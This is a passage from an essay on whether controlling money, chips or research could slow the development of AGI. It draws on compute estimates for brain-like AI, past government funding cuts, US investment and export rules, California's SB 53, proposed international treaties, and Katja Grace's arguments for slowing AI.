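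Byrnes also argued that the brain stores much less than its number of synapses suggests. Recording 100 bits every second for 25 years would come to about 10 gigabytes, and he doubted that people learn even that much. A reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card's 24 gigabytes, but he did not change his probabilities because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

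One commenter objected that a GPU reaches its top speed only on dense tables of numbers. Because the brain's connections are sparse, a GPU would spend most of its time multiplying by zero and would need about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Fetching the weights of a network that size from memory fast enough would also take about 100 GPUs. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, estimated that training would take about 1,000 GPUs, mainly for their memory. Byrnes answered that compact language models don't seem to use more calculation per thought than the brain does, but he lowered his probabilities slightly after reading Cannell's criticisms.

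Other people's guesses cover a much wider range. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, or about 3,600 RTX 4090s, five years after its first demonstration. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a century or more.

A well-funded small group could afford even Cannell's 1,000 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $17.5 million a year, slightly less than the $20 million Keen Technologies raised. But Byrnes's estimate applies to a design that people have already spent about three years making more efficient. He thinks he might be wrong mainly because researchers could miss an important principle of the brain and make up for it with brute force.

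Finding the design would also take more than one attempt. One of Byrnes's commenters estimated that a brain's lifetime of computing would cost $200,000. At that price, a hundred failed attempts at full size would cost $20 million, as much as Keen raised. Smaller tests would be much cheaper, but they would help only if the right method already looked better than the wrong ones in a small system.

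## Whether controlling money could slow development

A hundred full-size attempts at a brain-like AI might cost about $20 million. A smaller sum alarmed people on LessWrong in 2012, when Vicarious, a start-up that hoped to build AI modelled on the brain, had just raised $15 million. The opening post of *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a thread from that year, imagined that this would lead to $450 million of similar investments over ten years. The post estimated that a third of the money, if spent on basic AGI research, would buy about 1,500 person-years, and that any project that showed progress could easily get several hundred more.

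A third of $450 million is $150 million, so the estimate of 1,500 person-years assumes $100,000 for each. That is low, since Wheeler allowed $135,000 for an ordinary programmer in 2000, including overhead. At his rate, the money would buy about 1,100 person-years. One commenter replied that even 1,500 was small, because about 10,000 people were already doing research in AI-related fields and would put in at least 100,000 person-years over the same decade. The feared investment would add at most 1.5 percent to that. The commenter accepted that the private projects might be more promising than academic ones, but doubted that they could be a hundred times more so.

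Another commenter objected that most AI research was about narrow problems and had little to do with AGI theory such as AIXI. Somebody replied that machine learning was uncovering general ways to learn, while AIXI would probably never have much practical use. The reply now looks right, so blocking only the "AGI" money would have missed the research that mattered. Vicarious went on to raise roughly $250 million, and Alphabet bought it in 2022 for about $100 million. AlexNet, released the same year as the thread, needed two gaming cards worth $1,000.

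The wave of investment feared in 2012 would have totaled $450 million, an average of $45 million a year. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, over a thousand times that yearly average. Nvidia's July investment in Safe Superintelligence was 11 times the whole $450 million. Payments this large are much easier to find than the ones in the thread, but the people making them also have much more to lose from a funding cut.

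### What past cuts did

Governments have sharply cut AI funding several times because they thought the research was failing, not because they feared it would succeed.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outside opinion, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill approved of work on industrial automation and on the brain, but thought that attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots had failed. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible plans of twenty steps. After the report, the council reduced its support for AI, and research survived at only a few British universities.

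Geoffrey Hinton, later one of AlexNet's authors, was a doctoral student at Edinburgh at the time. He had trouble finding funding in Britain afterwards and moved to California, so the cut may have harmed Britain more than the field. The government changed its mind within ten years. In 1983 it responded to Japan's announcement of an ambitious computing project with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million over five years.

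In the United States, much of the early money came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, limited the department to funding research with a direct military purpose. DARPA still spent about $15 million on speech understanding from 1971. One resulting system, Harpy, recognised about 1,000 words, but the agency let the programme end in 1976 and didn't return to speech on that scale until the 1980s. Meanwhile, IBM funded a group that used statistics instead of hand-written rules about language, and this became the standard approach. DARPA made further cuts in 1987, when Jacob Schwartz, the new head of its computing office, decided that expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) were unlikely to produce much more progress.

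Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had worried Britain, ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about $400 million, nearly as much as the wave of investment imagined in 2012. Its engineers built parallel computers designed for logical reasoning, which they hoped would lead to machines that could converse and translate. The computers worked, but ordinary processors improved so fast that hardly anyone wanted specialized ones. The government funded the project for its full ten years, then paid for only a small follow-up. Because the project ended on schedule rather than through a sudden cut, it is better evidence about the choice of method than about the effect of money.

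Neural network research also went through periods with little funding. *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights can't compute some simple functions. American funders lost interest, but small groups carried on. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published a layered network for recognising shapes that resembles AlexNet in its general design. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method of working backwards through a network to find how each weight affects the error. Interest faded again in the 1990s, but from 2004 the Canadian research institute CIFAR paid for a modest programme that brought Hinton and a few like-minded researchers together.

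The funding cuts stopped particular projects and led researchers to move between countries, but they didn't stop the line of research that led to today's systems. That research survived because it was cheap. We can't conclude that cheap research always survives, though, because we wouldn't know about an idea whose last supporter gave up in 1974.

Nobody can say how much earlier deep learning would have arrived with steady funding, because the shortages of money and fast computers overlapped. More money for neural networks in 1975 might have brought the theory forward by years, but it couldn't have bought a 2012 graphics card or a million labelled photographs from the internet. Past funding cuts were also easy to make because few investors expected AI to be profitable soon. A cut today would have to withstand opposition from people who expect enormous profits.

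### How much time a cut might buy

Past rates of progress give a rough idea of the delay, at least for systems like today's. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If better algorithms save another factor of three, the effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, grows about 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. Suppose that a cut divides every developer's compute by *k* and that growth then continues at the old rate. The delay in years is

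*delay* = log *k* / log 13.5

Halving everyone's compute would delay progress by only about three months, and taking away nine-tenths of it would delay progress by about eleven.

Stopping the growth in compute has a larger effect. If compute stayed constant and algorithms still improved threefold a year, the progress that now takes one year would take log 13.5 / log 3, or about 2.4 years. With tenfold algorithmic progress, it would take about 1.7 years. To keep compute constant, a funding authority would have to hold spending down year after year, while falling prices let the same budget buy more chips.

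These calculations assume that algorithms improve at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that, up to 2023, most improvements only showed their value in large systems. If that still holds, a freeze would slow the algorithms too. One projection ties algorithmic progress to the growth of compute and uses OpenAI's spending plans, under which that growth slows. In one case, AI systems become reliable at month-long software tasks seven years later than the past trend suggests. None of this applies to a new learning method that needs little compute.

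### Today's rules and whom they miss

The oldest way to control research money is through public grants. A government can stop funding AI research at universities at any time, but this would hardly affect the leading companies, which are privately funded. It could slow the discovery of a new method more than the amount of money involved suggests. Byrnes thinks that progress towards AGI depends mainly on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and many such people live on academic salaries. But a general cut would also reduce AI safety research, and a researcher with a laptop can keep working after losing a grant.

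Governments can also restrict private investment. A US Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, limits American investment in Chinese AI companies. It forbids investment in companies that develop certain military and surveillance systems, or any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Investors have to notify the Treasury about many deals involving systems trained with more than 10²³ operations. In December 2025 Congress passed a successor, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, as part of the annual defence bill. The act adds Russia, Iran and several other countries, and gives the Treasury until March 2027 to write the new regulations.

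The rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares and doesn't limit investment in American laboratories. It wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company through his own hedge fund. The rule is meant to keep American money and expertise out of rival countries' military technology, not to slow AI everywhere.

Some state laws, including California's SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315, use a developer's financial scale as a trigger for regulation, but they don't limit spending. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of that revenue threshold, so the law may make developers more careful but will hardly slow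 them down.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Any cost threshold can miss dangerous models that fall below it, and lowering the threshold brings in more people who are doing nothing dangerous.

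Export controls can limit which chips a developer buys, however much money it has. Since October 2022, sellers have needed an American licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. This is good evidence that the controls can hurt even a well-funded developer. But DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 limits and which the American government didn't restrict until October 2023. Chinese developers can also use smuggled chips, Chinese chips or rented computers in other countries. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the controls by considering export licences for Nvidia's powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The controls also don't restrict what a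 small group in California or London can buy.

### Treaties that also restrict research

Members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

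The limit of 16 chips fits the two thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The larger run uses 280,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $560,000 at $2 per hour. The same arithmetic gives a dollar cost for the thresholds in all of these rules.

| Training operations | What happens above this level | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
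|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | 2,800 | $5,600 |
| 10²³ | US investment rule: notification | 28,000 | $56,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban | 280,000 | $560,000 |
| 10²⁵ | US investment rule: ban on investing | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53: developer's duties begin | 28 million | $56 million |

These costs assume very efficient training. DeepSeek-V3 needed over three times as many GPU-hours per operation, so real costs could be several times higher. Even so, a run that the treaty would ban costs about as much as a house in an expensive city. No authority could find such runs by watching large investments, so the treaty tracks chips. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, but they aren't sure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

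They also concede that limits on chips would not be enough. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could then produce it in a week. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A method other than deep learning might need far less computing from the start.

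The treaty would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part but think it is necessary. They suppose only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is plausible for people who work on frontier models, but much less so for asciilifeform's teenager, whom governments wouldn't know to check on.

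Plan A, a proposal by the non-profit AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence until about 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side could inspect. Controlling new chips is relatively easy because few companies design AI chips and few factories make them. The planners estimate that the two countries would find 98.5 percent of existing chips through customer records and other evidence, and calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

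Plan A would let developers earn and spend as much as they liked. The two governments would set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together, pausing in the mid-2030s at the level of the most brilliant people. Companies would have to show their research to each other, which reduces the reward for finding a better algorithm first, and the governments could agree to ban particular lines of work. But Plan A acknowledges that algorithms spread easily, so a secret project would learn of any new method as soon as everybody else did. One critic wanted to penalize passing on results and to ban new laboratories and new investment in existing ones.

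According to *Introducing Plan A*, such an agreement stops working once somebody can train a dangerous AI on the hardware of a university department, because anyone could be hiding that much hardware and neither side could be sure that the other was keeping its word. That point seems distant for present methods. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the same blog, reports the planners' estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. But if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, a single gaming computer might be enough, and the agreement would already be unable to prevent the training.

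Neither proposal is in force. Scher and colleagues say governments don't yet have the political will to adopt theirs, and Plan A's supporters put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

### Four cases

How much controlling money could slow development depends on what an AGI needs. The table combines the length of the code with who writes it and how much compute it needs. The costs are based on earlier estimates for comparable work, since nobody knows what AGI would cost.

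| What AGI needs | Main expense | Example of the cost | What funding control could do | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large codebase written by people | Salaries | $1.8 billion to $13.5 billion for 40 million lines | A great deal, if the main funders act together | Volunteers, and projects with many separate employers |
| Large codebase written by coding agents | Use of the agents, and checking their work | About $8 million for 40 million lines, perhaps ten times that | Something, mostly through the companies that supply the agents | Groups with moderate means, especially if they run open models |
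| Short code and much compute | Chips, electricity and experiments | About $5 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 | A great deal, especially combined with chip controls | Governments and rich companies outside the controls |
| Short code and little compute | Researchers' time | About $200,000 for a lifetime of brain-scale computing | Almost nothing | Nearly everyone |

The Linux comparison best supports funding control if AGI needs a very large codebase, because few organisations could afford such a large payroll or hide it. Even then, a project with as many separate employers as Linux could survive the loss of any one funder.

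If agents write the code, there is no payroll, which removes most of the cost. A wealthy individual could pay the remaining $8 million. Suppliers of the best models could refuse to serve a suspicious customer, but that controls access rather than money, and it stops working once open models are good enough for the job. Checking the code might cost much more than writing it, in which case funding would matter more than it appears to from the table.

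The third case looks most like current frontier AI, and whoever controls money or chips has power over such a project. Chips are easier to control, because money can reach a developer through many investors and shell companies, while every advanced chip comes from one of a few factories. Power over any particular level of ability fades as the cost of reproducing that level falls, and developers may also release their weights. Controlling money can therefore delay the first AGI of this kind for longer than it can delay later ones.

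If AGI needs only short code and little compute, controlling funding could slow it only by reducing the number of people looking for the idea. If each researcher has the same small chance of finding it each year, halving the number of researchers doubles the expected wait. But many researchers would keep looking without pay, and funders can't tell who is close to finding it. Cutting funding after the discovery would be too late. Byrnes expects that once the method is known and developed, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to use it to train a superintelligence.

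### The case for trying

If extra money speeds up research, less money should slow it down. Scientists often object that cutting funding for a risky technology is futile because somebody else will develop it anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that hardly anyone makes the same objection when a government proposes to increase funding.

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) makes the fullest case for trying to slow AI development. Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, includes a general fall in AI funding among the ways to do this, along with moving people and money to less dangerous work and halting some work until it is safe. She thinks many people dismiss the idea because they picture either sabotage or a miraculous world government. Many of the methods she considers are more ordinary, such as persuading funders and researchers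 to do something else, or changing what companies publish.

Her main evidence is that the world has held back many valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without an explicit agreement, countries have largely avoided genetically modifying babies, although doing so might make a country more competitive.

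Economic forces can also be weaker than people expect, even when nobody is trying to stop a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody put serious resources into turning it into a drug until 1939, though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Grace also criticises the habit of treating any obstacle that isn't absolute as worthless. A policy that delays most projects by three years can be useful even if one project escapes the delay, provided people use the time. This is a fair answer to the claim that slowing AI is pointless, but it is weaker where a single successful project would determine the outcome, as in Byrnes's scenario.

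Most of her examples are bans, safety rules or taboos, and these usually caused any shortage of money. The examples show that societies can restrain a valuable technology, but not that cutting funds is enough to do so while the activity remains legal, admired and profitable.

### Whether other funders would step in

Embryonic stem cell research is a better test of whether controlling money alone can slow development. American law already barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, so when James Thomson first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, a company called Geron paid for much of the work. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on cell lines that already existed, but not on new ones. California's voters responded in November 2004 by approving $3 billion of state funding over about ten years. Lawsuits then held up most of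 the money until 2007.

California did provide a large sum, but only after several years. The restriction failed to stop the research, though it could count as a partial success if the goal was a few years' delay. The delay for AI would probably be shorter, because California had to hold a vote and win in court, whereas investors already expect a return from AI and can move billions of dollars in weeks.

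Foreign competitors could also continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. These estimates cover the time needed to match the current leaders, and nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to AGI. They still suggest that one country's control of funding would delay development by months, and that a longer delay would require other countries to join.

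### Whether careful developers would lose most

Another objection is that pressure to slow down mostly affects the people who listen to it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, imagines the public demanding limits on AGI companies. In his scenario, the limits bind companies with safety teams but not those that say they are only building powerful tools. Grace reports Scott Alexander's similar argument that slowing the friendliest companies or countries lets more reckless ones reach AGI first.

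A rule can avoid part of this problem if it is based on something measurable. SB 53, for example, applies to a large developer whether or not it talks about AGI. The international problem is harder, because no American rule can make a foreign developer stop.

Grace replies that an arms race is often the wrong model. In her version of the game, building AI costs one unit. Whoever builds more takes ten units from the other side, but if anyone builds, there is also a chance *p* that everybody loses everything they have, which is ten units each. The payoffs to one side are

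| | The other side waits | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| This side waits | 0 | −10 |

If *p* is below 0.45, building is better whatever the other side does, as in the usual arms race. If *p* is above 0.9, waiting is always better. Between those values, each side should do what the other does. Grace gives the example of a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the other side waits, building has an expected payoff of −1 and waiting has a payoff of 0, so waiting is better. If the other side builds, building is better, with −6 compared to −10 for waiting.

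The numbers are invented, as she says, and real governments disagree about *p*. A government that thinks the risk is 5 percent will race even if its rival thinks the risk is much higher. But the game shows why a cut in one country might be useful as part of an offer to the other side and harmful on its own.

In 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg, who proved the theorem about predictors, argued for funding several AGI teams instead of withholding money. A funder who supports a team, unlike one who refuses, can attach conditions to the money and find out what the team is doing. Supporting several teams also avoids having to guess which one will succeed. But the money adds to the total effort, and the funder's influence lasts only as long as the team needs the money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind partly because he was worried about safety. Google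 bought the company in 2014, which gave it a much richer source of money.

If AGI needs only short code and little compute, Legg's approach is more suitable than cutting funding. A small team with a promising idea may not need much money, but it might accept some, and then at least one outsider would know about its work. A safety-minded funder would have to be enormously rich to have any influence over frontier companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

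### Whether a delay would lead to a sudden advance

If developers stop large training runs but chips and algorithms keep improving, the first company to start again can make a much larger jump. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same amount of compute would be 3⁵ = 243 times as effective, even if chips didn't improve. People who worry about this often call it an overhang. A slow and visible approach to AGI might then become a fast one, leaving less time to notice and correct problems.

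Plan A's design creates a version of this risk, because its data centres keep growing while the rules limit what developers may do with them. A follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, mentions a criticism by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could speed up its own development. He compares the extra compute to "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, developers could quickly use all of it for the kind of research the agreement had prevented.

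A cut in funding would leave less hardware available for a later surge in AI development than a ban on training would, because companies with less money buy fewer chips and build fewer data centres. It would also slow algorithmic progress if most improvements depend on large experiments, so the factor of 243 is probably too high for a real freeze. The cut would have less effect on chips made for other purposes. Gaming cards improved without money from AI funders during the years when neural networks attracted little funding, and two of them were later enough to train AlexNet.
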